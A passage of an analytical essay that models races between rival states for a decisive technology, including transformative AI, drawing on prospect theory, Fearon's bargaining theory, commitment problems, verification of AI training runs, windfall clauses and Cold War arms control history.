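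Levy pointed out that people get used to gains almost at once but to losses slowly, so two neighbours may have different reference points. After a border moves, the state that gained land may treat the new line as normal while the state that lost it still treats the old one as normal. Levy hypothesised that political leaders take excessive risks to recover what they have lost, and also to defend what they have recently won. Taliaferro used similar ideas to explain why powerful countries persist with failing interventions in distant regions. In his account, senior officials refuse to accept losses of power, status or prestige, as Germany's did in the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911.

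Such explanations are difficult to test. Levy thought the laboratory results were sound, since the main effects had survived many attempts to explain them away, including experiments with real money. But participants in these experiments know the odds, make one choice and face no opponent. Historians also usually have to guess a leader's reference point. Saddam Hussein may have refused to leave Kuwait because he already regarded it as his and saw withdrawal as a loss. He may equally have found the situation before the invasion unacceptable and thought a war was worth the risk. If historians infer the reference point from the decision it is supposed to explain, they can make the theory fit any decision. Levy also noted that the willingness to gamble to avoid losses may disappear when the losses are catastrophic. The last row of the table is therefore the least reliable, because it involves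 a choice between partial and total defeat.

O'Neill objected to many of the historical cases on other grounds. McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* applied prospect theory to four episodes in American foreign policy. Her work on the Suez crisis of 1956 contrasted Britain and France, which intervened, with the United States, which stayed out. O'Neill replied that the contrast shows only that Britain and France were more willing to take risks than the United States. He also noticed that writers on prospect theory mostly chose decisions that leaders later regretted. They might study Kennedy's Bay of Pigs invasion, for example, but not his blockade of Cuba, also a gamble, which succeeded.

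### What politicians do when researchers test them

Politicians seem unusually willing to take risks, at least by their own account. *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* (Heß, von Scheve and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey from late 2011 in which members of the Bundestag rated their willingness to take risks far higher than average people did, and higher than even the self-employed did.

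Politicians' choices in experiments are closer to other people's. A team led by Peter Loewen gave 154 Belgian, Canadian and Israeli members of parliament a well-known problem about a deadly disease, as Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* reported. When the options were described as numbers of deaths, 82% of the Belgians and 68% of the Israelis chose to gamble on saving everyone, even though the gamble would kill as many people on average as the certain option. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) found that Dutch members of parliament also departed from expected utility in the way that prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people. These politicians seemed to set their reference point more by votes than by policy. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, elected politicians were less cautious than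 students about gains and less inclined to gamble over losses.

People differ widely around these averages. Kowert and Hermann (1997), in *Who takes risks?*, found that some people were especially willing to take risks for gains and others were especially unwilling to take them when facing losses, the reverse of what prospect theory predicts. They concluded that students of conflict need to look at leaders' characters as well as how leaders see their situation.

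*International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk* (Weitsman and Shambaugh 2002) found that democracies were more risk-averse than other states, and that states moving from autocracy to democracy took more risks than stable democracies. But it relied on an indicator by Bueno de Mesquita that treats a state as risk-averse if its foreign policy leaves other states with little to gain from attacking it. O'Neill had already pointed out that a state may have chosen such a policy for other reasons and be safe through luck.

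None of these studies measured how a government would weigh a stalemate against an even chance of total victory or total defeat. Other research described by O'Neill suggests that a person's attitude towards one kind of danger, such as physical or financial danger, is fairly stable but differs from her attitude towards other kinds. A politician's choices between lotteries may therefore be weak evidence of how she would choose in a war. In the 2026 race experiment, too, a player's choice among gambles didn't predict how she would race. The evidence doesn't justify an *h* of 0.71 for any actual state, and it gives some reasons to expect a higher value and others to expect a lower one.

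### When only one side is risk-averse

Because attitudes to risk vary so much, a cautious government may face a rival that isn't cautious. Suppose one state in the worked example has square-root utility and the other is risk-neutral. The risk-neutral state gains 0.085 by racing, whatever the other does. The cautious state can predict this, and does better to race too. It ends up with 0.47 instead of the 0.71 it would have had if both held back.

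Restraint without an agreement therefore requires both states to have an *h* above 0.59. This is stricter than the condition for Tomasik's compromises, where a deal could benefit both sides even if only one disliked risk.

The cautious state may not know whether its rival is cautious or risk-neutral. If it expects a cautious rival to hold back and a risk-neutral one to race, it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to be cautious. A state that tries to look tough in public makes it harder for its rival to believe it is cautious, even if it would privately much rather have half the province than fight for all of it.

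### How much overconfidence undoes caution?

Suppose both states have square-root utility, but each overestimates its chance of winning any decisive contest by the same amount, whoever races. The defensive motive doesn't change, because it depends on how much racing improves a state's chances, and the error raises its estimated chances equally whether or not it races. The temptation to race alone grows, because a state that does so gives up a sure half for a contest it thinks it is more likely to win.

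If a state overrates its chances, the temptation becomes *q*(*w* + error − *h*) − *c*, so it makes the same choices as an accurate state whose *h* is lower by the size of the error. An error of 0.207, or about 21 percentage points, makes a state with an *h* of 0.707 act like a risk-neutral one, whatever the values of *q*, *w* and *c*. In the worked example, such a state believes that it would win 86% of decisive contests if it raced alone and 71% if both raced. Its rival believes the same, so their estimates of their own chances in a mutual race add up to 141%.

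Restraint becomes impossible well before that.

| Each side overrates its chances by | Temptation | Trust needed for restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | −0.10 | 46% |
| 5 points | −0.06 | 60% |
| 10 points | −0.01 | 88% |
| 15 points | +0.03 | Both race |
| 21 points | +0.085 | Both race, like risk-neutral states |

The limit is about 11 points. It is less than one point for the mildly risk-averse rivals of the first section, whose *h* is 0.6, and about 33 points for Forethought's great powers, whose *h* is about 0.92. Underrating its chances makes a state less tempted to race alone, as greater risk aversion would.

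I know of no good measurement of how much governments overrate their chances in this kind of race, but errors of 10 or 20 percentage points seem entirely possible when nobody can calculate the odds. In a 2025 post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz pointed out that the United States failed to achieve its goals in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far more powerful than its opponents. We can't estimate the average error from three failures chosen to support an argument, but they do show that leaders can be right that they are stronger and still be wrong about whether they will win.

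Mateusz used these wars mainly to question whether AI would soon give either the United States or China a decisive advantage, which in the model is a doubt about *q*. Overestimating *q* affects cautious states differently from overconfidence about *w*. If states with square-root utility believe that *q* is 0.9 when it is really 0.2, they are less tempted to race alone, because they expect to risk their half more often. But their defensive motive rises from −0.02 to 0.085, so each may race for fear that the other will. If both race, they have paid for a technology that leaves four in five contests in stalemate. Mateusz feared that the United States and China could end up like this, with stronger weapons on both sides and a standoff like that of the Cold War.

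## Can rivals strike and keep a bargain not to race?

Two states that would both lose by racing could agree to divide the province and not build the weapon. A more decisive weapon makes such a deal more attractive to cautious rivals, as the second section showed. But it also lets a state that breaks the deal win so completely that nobody is left to punish it.

### Which divisions would both sides accept?

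Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when fighting always brings losses that a settlement would avoid. In his example, two players can divide $100 in any way they agree on, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 on average. Risk-neutral players should therefore both prefer any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70 to a fight. Fearon called this set of splits the bargaining range.

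The costs of fighting and risk aversion both widen the range. If fighting cost nothing, risk-neutral players could agree only on an even split, and they would be indifferent between that and a fight. Two players with square-root utility would still accept any split that gave each of them between $25 and $75.

In the model, both sides race if they don't reach a deal, so the least a side will accept is the certainty equivalent of that race. The table shows the shares of the province each side could receive in a deal both would sign, leaving out the cost of racing.

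| Attitude to risk | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral | 50% only | 50% only |
| Square-root utility | 44% to 56% | 27% to 73% |
| Logarithmic utility (Forethought's great powers) | 23% to 77% | 1.5% to 98.5% |

For risk-neutral states, a cost of 0.05 widens the range to between 45% and 55%, whatever *q* is. For risk-averse states, the technology itself widens the range.

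Fearon distinguished three things people might mean when they say a technology favours attack. It might improve the odds of whoever attacks first, make attacking cheaper, or make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. In the third case, both sides may expect to gain less from war, so the bargaining range widens and war may become less likely. Fearon pointed out that this contradicts the usual view that offensive advantages cause wars. But his conclusion applies only to changes in variance, and the technology in the present model also improves the odds of a side that races alone.

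When one side is stronger, a decisive technology can also shift the range of divisions both sides would accept. Suppose both states have square-root utility and the stronger one would win 80% of decisive contests. With the old weapons (*q* = 0.2), the stronger state would accept any share above 53%, and its rival would concede up to 63%. With the new weapon (*q* = 0.9), the range runs from 63% to 94%. A border that gave the stronger state 55% would satisfy both with the old weapons, but with the new one the stronger state would want a larger share.

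The rivals may also disagree about where the range is. If each of Fearon's players is sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split can satisfy both. In the model, two states with square-root utility have no range left once each believes it would win more than 71% of decisive contests, whatever *q* is. Like Tomasik, Fearon expected careful reasoners to converge on one estimate, so he attributed lasting disagreement to one side knowing something the other doesn't.

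Telling a rival about one's military strength may not help the two sides reach a bargain. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe an unsupported claim of Japanese strength, and Japan could have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it. A government with a secret research programme has the same difficulty, because it could demand a better deal by showing what it has built, but its rival might then copy the work or learn how to counter it.

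### Why an acceptable bargain can still fail

Fearon's main example of a deal that both sides want but can't keep involves two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other's promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side would later gain by breaking it.

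Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that commitment is the obstacle in more cases than Fearon had thought. Fearon had suggested that states might have no acceptable bargain if they enjoyed gambling or if the prize could not be divided. Powell replied that they could always agree to a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the destruction. For example, a fair draw could decide which prince takes a throne. But the loser may refuse to accept the result, so the lottery works only if both sides can commit to honoring it.

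A side deciding whether to honour a deal compares its share with what it could get by racing while the other holds back. Racing alone is usually better for it than a mutual race. The table shows the least that each state with square-root utility must receive, again leaving out the cost of racing.

| Decisiveness | To prefer the deal to a mutual race | To prefer it to racing alone, *w* = 0.65 | To prefer it to racing alone, *w* = 0.9 |
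| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *q* = 0.2 | 44% | 48% | 56% |
| *q* = 0.9 | 27% | 43% | 78% |

Two equal states can keep a deal without outside help only if neither requires more than half the province to do so. If a lone racer wins 65% of decisive contests, the range of shares that would keep both states in the deal widens from 48–52% to 43–57% as the technology becomes more decisive. If a lone racer wins 90%, no division holds at either level of decisiveness. The states' combined requirements exceed the whole province by 12 percentage points with the less decisive technology and by 56 with the more decisive one. With the more decisive technology, both states would sign almost any treaty, but in the 90% case each would keep it only if it received more than three quarters of the province.

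Powell found the same mechanism in several kinds of commitment problem. A bargain breaks down when power shifts between the sides by more than they jointly save by staying at peace. Suppose a war would permanently destroy a tenth of the province's yearly income, and one state has a 50% chance of winning this year but only a 30% chance from next year on. If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the income from then on. If it waits, its rival can insist on 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, leaving it 37%. The rival could offer it all of this year's income as compensation, but couldn't credibly promise it more than 37% in later years, because the rival would by then be strong enough to take the rest back.

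If the declining state values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, fighting is worth 4.5 years of the full income to it and waiting is worth at most 4.33 years, so it fights. If the shift were ten percentage points instead of twenty, the state would have 46% after waiting and would accept the deal.

A first-strike advantage works the same way, as Powell showed, because a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to move first. In the province example, a state that races alone gets a larger share on average than one that lets its rival race alone. With a *w* of 0.9, the gap is 0.16 at *q* = 0.2 and 0.72 at *q* = 0.9. If racing costs each state 0.05, two risk-neutral states save only 0.10 between them by not racing, so neither technology allows a self-enforcing deal.

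Some concessions also shift power, such as giving up a mountain pass that makes the next attack easier. Powell calculated that if war destroys 10% of what is at stake, a single concession must raise the other side's chance of winning by about 11 percentage points to make war certain between patient states. Smaller concessions can follow one another without a war. Closing a laboratory and dispersing its engineers may be a large concession, since a state can't rebuild a team overnight if the other side cheats. Rivals have a better chance of avoiding such a large shift in power if they each dismantle a little at a time than if they promise to abandon everything on the same day.

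### Does the threat of a renewed race keep the peace?

People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep a bargain with no one to enforce it, because anyone who breaks it loses the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose that every year the two states can either keep the deal, with half the province each, or race. If one breaks the deal and the result is a stalemate, the other notices, and from then on both race every year until someone wins. Suppose also that both are extremely patient, so the cost and delay of the race don't matter to them compared with the final result.

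A state that keeps the deal gets *h*. A state that breaks it provokes a decisive contest at once with probability *q*, and wins that contest with probability *w*. Otherwise it enters a mutual race in which it has an even chance of winning in the end. The deal therefore holds only if

*qw* + (1 − *q*)/2 ≤ *h*.

With square-root utility and a *w* of 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 0.71. Breaking it is worth 0.58 at *q* = 0.2 and 0.86 at *q* = 0.9, so the threat works for the old weapons but not for the new one. The table shows the highest *q* at which the deal holds.

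| Lone racer's chance of winning | Risk-neutral | Mildly risk-averse (*h* = 0.6) | Square-root utility | Logarithmic great powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *w* = 0.65 | Never | 0.67 | Always | Always |
| *w* = 0.75 | Never | 0.40 | 0.83 | Always |
| *w* = 0.9 | Never | 0.25 | 0.52 | Always |
| *w* = 1 | Never | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

In many repeated games, players who care enough about the future can sustain almost any cooperation. Here patience helps only up to a point, because a decisive win ends the punishment. A state that cheats will face the renewed race four times out of five at *q* = 0.2, but only one time in ten at *q* = 0.9. Fearon made the same point about the gunslingers, since tit-for-tat is no use to a player killed by the first defection.

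The punishment, a mutual race, is also weak for risk-neutral states. It gives each state half the province on average, as the deal does, so it hurts them only through its costs, which end when someone wins. A state that breaks the deal therefore risks almost nothing and gains a better chance of winning the first contest.

The deal is harder to keep when states are less patient. If the states with square-root utility value each year at 90% of the one before, the highest *q* at which the deal holds when *w* is 0.9 falls from 0.52 to about 0.46. The threat to keep racing after a breach may also be less believable than it looks. If the breach ended in stalemate, both states would be better off returning to the deal than racing to the end, and a state that expects its rival to forgive it has less reason to keep the deal in the first place.

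*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a blog post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, attributes present-day peace largely to this kind of repeated game, in which a state that starts a nuclear war can expect retaliation. A country that saw its rival becoming immune to retaliation might attack first, even if the rival did not intend to use its lead, because the rival could not prove its intentions.

### Catching a breach in time

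The table assumes that a state notices a breach only after the first contest. If it notices earlier, it can start racing too, and the cheat loses its advantage. If it notices in time with probability *D*, the cheat's average chance of winning a decisive contest falls from *w* to

½ + (1 − *D*)(*w* − ½).

With a *w* of 0.9, an even chance of detection lowers this to 0.7. The next table shows how likely detection must be to remove the temptation in the one-shot game, with the same *w* and racing reducing the racer's payoff by 0.05.

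| Decisiveness | Risk-neutral | Mildly risk-averse (*h* = 0.6) | Square-root utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *q* = 0.2 | 38% | 13% | None required |
| *q* = 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 23% |
| *q* = 0.9 | 86% | 61% | 34% |

Risk aversion makes imperfect monitoring much more useful. But the 34% chance of detection in the bottom row is a bare minimum. It only just deters a state from cheating, so the state will keep the deal only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. With a 65% chance of detection, it would keep the deal even if it thought its rival only 50% likely to do so.

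Whether any real system could reach such figures depends on what inspectors can see. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the website War on the Rocks, considered an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain amount of computation. A training run is the computation that produces a new model. Large runs use thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and a visible building, so they are easier to find than a biological weapons programme inside a vaccine factory. An inspector might have to know how many chips a country has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing to check that a run stayed below the limit.

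The same information would show how fast a country could mobilise its computers for a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises its work. Daley argued that this sets off a loop in which a country that fears spying restricts the inspectors, the restrictions leave more doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the deal at home use the doubt to demand more inspections. In 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, and they never agreed on a number. Both figures were political rather than technical judgements about how much doubt to tolerate.

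Better technology doesn't necessarily break the loop, because software that is better at spotting a forbidden run is also better at extracting secrets from the data. Daley therefore mainly proposed designing monitoring that separates proof of compliance from other information, and letting the inspected country check what the inspectors have kept. He thought it was unclear whether this could work against a hostile state.

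In the model, detection counts only if it comes early enough for a response. As Daley put it, a system that finds a forbidden run after the AI model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. He recommended continuing checks during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that rise in steps. The limit on computation would also need updating, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and some AI models improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run.

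Daley assumed that both countries want the warning. He acknowledged that a country expecting its lead to be lasting and decisive would have no reason to accept monitoring, which can only weaken that lead. In the model, such a country's chance of winning a decisive contest is above its *h*. Verification can protect a bargain that both sides want to keep, but it does little to persuade such a country to make one.

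### Sharing the technology

A leader might instead offer the laggard money or know-how to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) shows why money often fails and why know-how can work better. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is so far ahead that the laggard can't threaten to catch up. If it pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. When the leader shares some of its discoveries, the laggard gets better at research each time, so it can still rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing.

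The draft's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons. In the model, two states pursue a transformative AI, and neither knows how many discoveries it will take. Research costs money and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Each discovery also brings immediate benefits, which a state enjoys in full only while its rival lacks that discovery.

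Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between the two never changes. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts its own research, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gains knowledge without doing its own research, the leader is certain to finish first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

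Whether both states keep a bargain not to race depends on the size of the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the last one required. A state working alone would therefore take 25 periods on average. Once one state wins, it gains 1 in every period and the loser loses 4. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race because it has little to fear. Both keep the bargain only when the gap is exactly two discoveries.

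Stafford and Trager called this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the everyday benefits of research are large enough that even a distant laggard would keep working. If those benefits are small, a laggard far enough behind gives up, with or without a deal. If they are very large, the rivals cannot reach a deal, whatever the gap between them.

Perhaps surprisingly, higher stakes can make the leader more willing to share. A leader with a lot to lose wants to keep its rival out of the race even when the rival's chances are poor, so it will share even when its lead is larger. Likewise, in the province example, two cautious rivals have a wider range of possible deals when the weapon is more decisive.

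The laggard concedes much more than the leader in this deal. The leader still builds the transformative AI and doesn't share the final discovery, so only the laggard shows restraint by the definition used here. The laggard accepts because its chance of winning was small and because defeat in the model brings a fixed loss per period, which the benefits along the way can outweigh. A state that expected to lose its independence might not accept the deal however far behind it was, and after the last discovery it would have no way to enforce the terms.

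The scheme doesn't need perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager thought a little cheating by the laggard could even help, since it would make the deal more attractive to join. They also thought that cheating enough to threaten the leader would require hiring and equipment that spies could probably detect.

### Sharing the prize

Rivals can also make victory less decisive by promising beforehand that the winner will hand something over. In the province, suppose the winner of a decisive contest must give the loser a share *s*. For risk-neutral states, winning is then better than losing by only 1 − 2*s*, so both the temptation and the defensive motive become

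*q*(*w* − ½)(1 − 2*s*) − *c*.

With *q* = 0.9, *w* = 0.65 and *c* = 0.05, a promise of 32% is enough to make both states hold back. If *w* is 0.9, the promise has to be 43%. Risk aversion alone can't make both states hold back because, as the third section showed, it doesn't affect the defensive motive.

A small promise to share can be worse than none, though, because it also insures the side that starts the race. Suppose the states have square-root utility, *w* is 0.65 and racing costs only 0.02. Without a promise, the temptation is −0.07 and the states are in a trust dilemma. If the winner must hand over a fifth, racing alone becomes less risky, the temptation rises to +0.01 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of 40% removes both motives to race.

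*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies prize sharing to firms that skimp on safety. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a firm promises to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The paper adds this clause to the race between speed and safety in *Racing to the Precipice*. In that model, when every team's capability is public, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

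A clause that commits the winner to donate part of its profits reduces enmity, because the money goes to something the loser cares about. Suppose each of two firms considers a rival's victory 90% as bad as a disaster, and the donations 40% as bad. If one firm leads by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.9, so the technology works a third of the time. The leader's expected payoff is 0.33 and the other firm's is 0.03. A pledge to donate 77% of the winnings is just enough to ensure that the technology works, and it raises the payoffs to 0.69 and 0.48. The leader does better despite giving away most of its prize, because the technology no longer has a two-in-three chance of failing.

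Bova and colleagues found that firms have the most reason to agree to the clause when the race is most dangerous, and that a firm would rarely want to withdraw after learning everyone's position. In the example, the leader would regret a 77% pledge only if its lead turned out to be above about 0.62, which happens in 14% of races if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But if the firms value the good causes no more than a disaster, the clause costs the winner money without making the firms more careful.

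A firm might hope that its rivals will sign the pledge while it stays out. Bova and colleagues therefore suggested that it should bind only if every competitor joins, so that no firm loses by signing first. They were less sure how to stop a winner from breaking the pledge, since winning might give it the power to disrupt any lawsuit against it.

The bargain can fail if rivals doubt that the winner will pay. If the risk-neutral states in the province think there is only an even chance of payment, the share they must promise rises from 32% to 63%, and a winner who kept that promise would end up with less than the loser. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* recommends agreements that share power as well as benefits, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake. Sharing power also helps with doubts about payment, because a loser with a veto over the system, or with control of some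 of the machinery it runs on, doesn't have to rely on the winner's generosity.

### Armed peace and the appeal of settling things for good

Rivals who can't trust each other's promises may stay at peace because both keep enough weapons to make a breach unattractive. They must then keep paying for those weapons, and a decisive war is one way to end that expense.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, modelled two countries that dispute a resource over two periods. In each period they arm, and then they either fight or divide the resource according to their strength. A war destroys part of the resource and ends trade between them, but it gives the winner a future advantage and lets it spend less on guns. Both sides have already bought the current period's weapons when they choose between war and peace, so the winner saves money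 only later. In the model, an armed settlement is therefore more likely to last when war is very destructive and when the countries care little about the future.

This reverses the usual result in repeated games, where caring about the future helps cooperation. The difference again arises because victory is final.

A decisive weapon strengthens the case for war in such a setting. In the second section's example, each state spends a tenth of the province's value to guard its half. Armed peace is then worth 0.4 a year to a risk-neutral state, while a war is worth 0.42 with the old weapons and 0.49 with the new ones. If such a state cared mainly about the long run, it would start a war with the old weapons only if the fighting destroyed less than about 5% of the province, but with the new ones it would accept the destruction of up to 18%. A state with square-root utility would keep the armed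 peace in both cases, even if war destroyed nothing.

Powell thought President Eisenhower had weighed this trade-off. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the endless cost of deterring it might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He added that the United States might have to consider starting a war at a time of its own choosing. He didn't start one, and the letter shows only that a leader responsible for paying for deterrence had considered the argument.

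Garfinkel and Syropoulos found that large gains from trade can support peace even when neither country arms. When the gains are smaller and war is only moderately destructive, armed peace may last only between countries of unequal size. Countries of similar size compete harder and spend more on guns, so each would save more by eliminating the other.

Disarming completely would save the most, but it makes a breach easier. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo*, studied two countries that choose at the same time whether to arm and whether to go to war. The odds of winning follow Tullock's formula, so a country that stays unarmed because it expects peace is certain to lose to one that arms at all. The paper's formulas imply that two equal countries with nothing safe from seizure can keep an unarmed peace only if war would destroy at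 least half of everything. Otherwise, the attacker's spoils are worth more than what it already has. If half of each country's output is safe from seizure, war has to destroy only a third of everything.

A rich country can sometimes buy this kind of peace without a promise in return. If war would destroy 60% of the two countries' combined output, an attacker could take the remaining 40%, so a country that owns only 30% would attack and one that owns 40% would not. The rich country can give its neighbour the extra 10% and leave it with no reason to arm. But if war would destroy only 40%, an attacker could take 60%, and no transfer can give both countries that much.

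## Has the prospect of a decisive technology made rivals hold back?

Governments have several times had to choose between racing for a weapon that might bring total victory and agreeing with a rival to limit it. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit defences against nuclear missiles. The model gives reason to ask, in each case, how decisive the technology looked, who expected to win, and what the two sides were actually giving up.

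### Hope and fear

In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a volume of essays that set out many of the basic ideas of arms control. Carter (1991), in *Emerging Themes in Nuclear Arms Control*, reported the writers' argument that rivals can agree when each gives up hope of gaining an advantage through all-out competition but fears that the other might gain one. He said they expected this to be common, because war is uncertain and most nations are cautious about it.

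Both rivals can meet this condition if they are cautious or pessimistic, even though they can't both be more likely to lose than to win. In the worked example of the third section, a state with square-root utility doesn't want to race alone even though it would win 65% of decisive contests, but it does want to race if its rival does. If both states are instead risk-neutral but each underrates its chances by 20 percentage points, the temptation to race alone falls from 0.085 to −0.095, the defensive motive stays at 0.085, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. Carter's "conservative" nations could be either cautious or pessimistic, and a historian can't tell which from their decisions alone.

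### An offer from the side that was ahead

Bernard Baruch, an American delegate to the United Nations, presented the plan for international control in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would run or supervise dangerous atomic work everywhere, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009) attributes the plan's failure to the Soviet Union, which was already working hard on its own bomb and had no interest in giving it up.

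The bomb looked decisive mainly when only one side had it. Soon after Hiroshima, the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces had existed to win wars but would now have to prevent them. If he was right, a state without the bomb could lose everything, while two states that had it would be back in a stalemate. In the model, *q* would then be high when one side races and low when both do.

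This gives a cautious laggard a very strong reason to race. Suppose nine in ten wars are decisive when only one side has the bomb, and that side wins 90% of the decisive ones, but only two in ten are decisive when both sides have it. A laggard with square-root utility then gains 0.45 by building its own bomb, after subtracting a building cost of 0.05. The gain is larger because the laggard dislikes risk, as it was for the deadlocked armies in the third section.

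The plan also asked the two sides to take different risks. The Soviet Union would have had to open its programme while the Americans still had their weapons, and the Americans would have kept their knowledge whatever happened later. The Americans would have given up nothing until the controls worked, so their offer is weak evidence that a leader will surrender a decisive advantage. We can't tell how much of the Soviet refusal came from fear of losing and how much from hope of matching or passing the United States.

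According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, almost a decade passed before the next serious effort. The institute attributes the first real agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, to the invention of thermonuclear weapons and public concern about fallout from tests. Every test adds to the shared harm from fallout, so a government has a reason to stop testing even if its rival continues.

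*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the test ban treaty also helped to settle a dispute over Germany, because a country that can't test in the atmosphere will find it much harder to develop a bomb. The Soviet Union feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and the Americans wanted the Soviets to leave West Berlin alone. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, told the Senate that the ban could increase American superiority, since the United States was better at the underground tests that the treaty allowed. Support for the treaty therefore came from a fear of shared harm, a political bargain over Germany and the American hope of staying ahead.

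### Stability as a stalemate worth keeping

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, wanted arms control to preserve a stalemate. Gavin (2026) explains in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that, on this view, a nuclear rivalry is most stable when neither side can destroy the other's weapons by attacking first, so any attacker can expect a devastating reply. Albert Wohlstetter had argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that matching the enemy's weapons isn't enough, because a defender needs weapons that will still work after an attack.

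Disarmament can make an attack more attractive. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives an example in which each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to threaten a punishing reply. If a treaty allows each side 400, an attacker that fires all of them leaves the defender with 200 on average. If the treaty allows each side 100, only 50 survive on average, which is too few for that reply, so an attack looks more attractive.

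*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of university course notes, gives a rough formula for instability:

(*D*₁ − *D*₂) × (*d*₁ − *d*₂).

*D*₁ is the damage one side could do by striking first, and *D*₂ is the damage it could do after being struck. The lowercase letters stand for the other side's figures. If each side could do 100 units of damage by striking first but only 20 by striking second, instability is 80 × 80 = 6,400. If both protect their weapons well enough to do 90 units of damage by striking second, instability falls to 10 × 10 = 100. The two sides' losses from striking second are multiplied because each side's fear of waiting increases the other's.

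By this measure, the American monopoly of 1946 was perfectly stable, because a side without bombs loses no nuclear force by waiting. But the formula measures only the pressure to strike quickly in a crisis. It leaves out the Soviet Union's complaint, which was that it had nothing to strike back with.

Schelling also wanted the United States to exploit the fear that sustained the stalemate. In a 1961 memo to President Kennedy about the crisis over West Berlin, he argued that any use of nuclear weapons there should aim to raise the risk for the Soviet Union, not to win the battle. Gavin saw a contradiction between this advice and the advice to stabilise the balance. In terms of the model, two rivals may accept that neither can win an all-out war and still compete by threatening a shared disaster.

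### Why two rivals limited their defences

One reason to ban missile defences is that they could let a country strike first and survive the retaliation, even if they are little use against a full attack. This could turn a stalemate into a contest that one side might win. Suppose each side has 200 missiles and one builds interceptors that can stop 90. If its rival launches everything, 110 missiles still arrive. But if the side with the interceptors strikes first and destroys 100, its rival has only 100 left to launch, and ten get through.

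The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, later reduced to one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that American officials supported limits for very different reasons.

| Official | Reason for accepting limits | Main motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President Johnson and McNamara | A race in defences would be expensive and unpopular, and more arms racing was futile | Cost of racing |
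| William Rogers (State Department) and Gerard Smith (Arms Control and Disarmament Agency) | Defences would upset the balance with the Soviet Union | Preserving the stalemate |
| Melvin Laird and David Packard (Defense Department) | Congress wouldn't pay to match an unlimited Soviet system, and the United States could build a better one later | Fear of losing now, hope of winning later |

Laird and Packard still hoped for an advantage. They thought American electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce far better defences than the Soviet Union could build, and in 1969 Laird proposed a system with a dozen major sites. The Senate passed funding for the first phase that August by a single vote. Convinced that Congress would go no further, the two officials switched to supporting very low limits for both sides. They changed their minds in 1970, when the Senate seemed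 more willing to pay, and the Defense Department began asking for four American sites to one Soviet site. The Soviet Union insisted on equality, and President Nixon settled for it.

A state that can't race anyway gives up little by signing a treaty, and it gains if the treaty stops its rival. In the worked example, such a treaty is worth 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.35) = 0.135 to a risk-neutral state whose own legislature has already stopped it from racing. The Defense Department's support is therefore little evidence that it disliked gambles.

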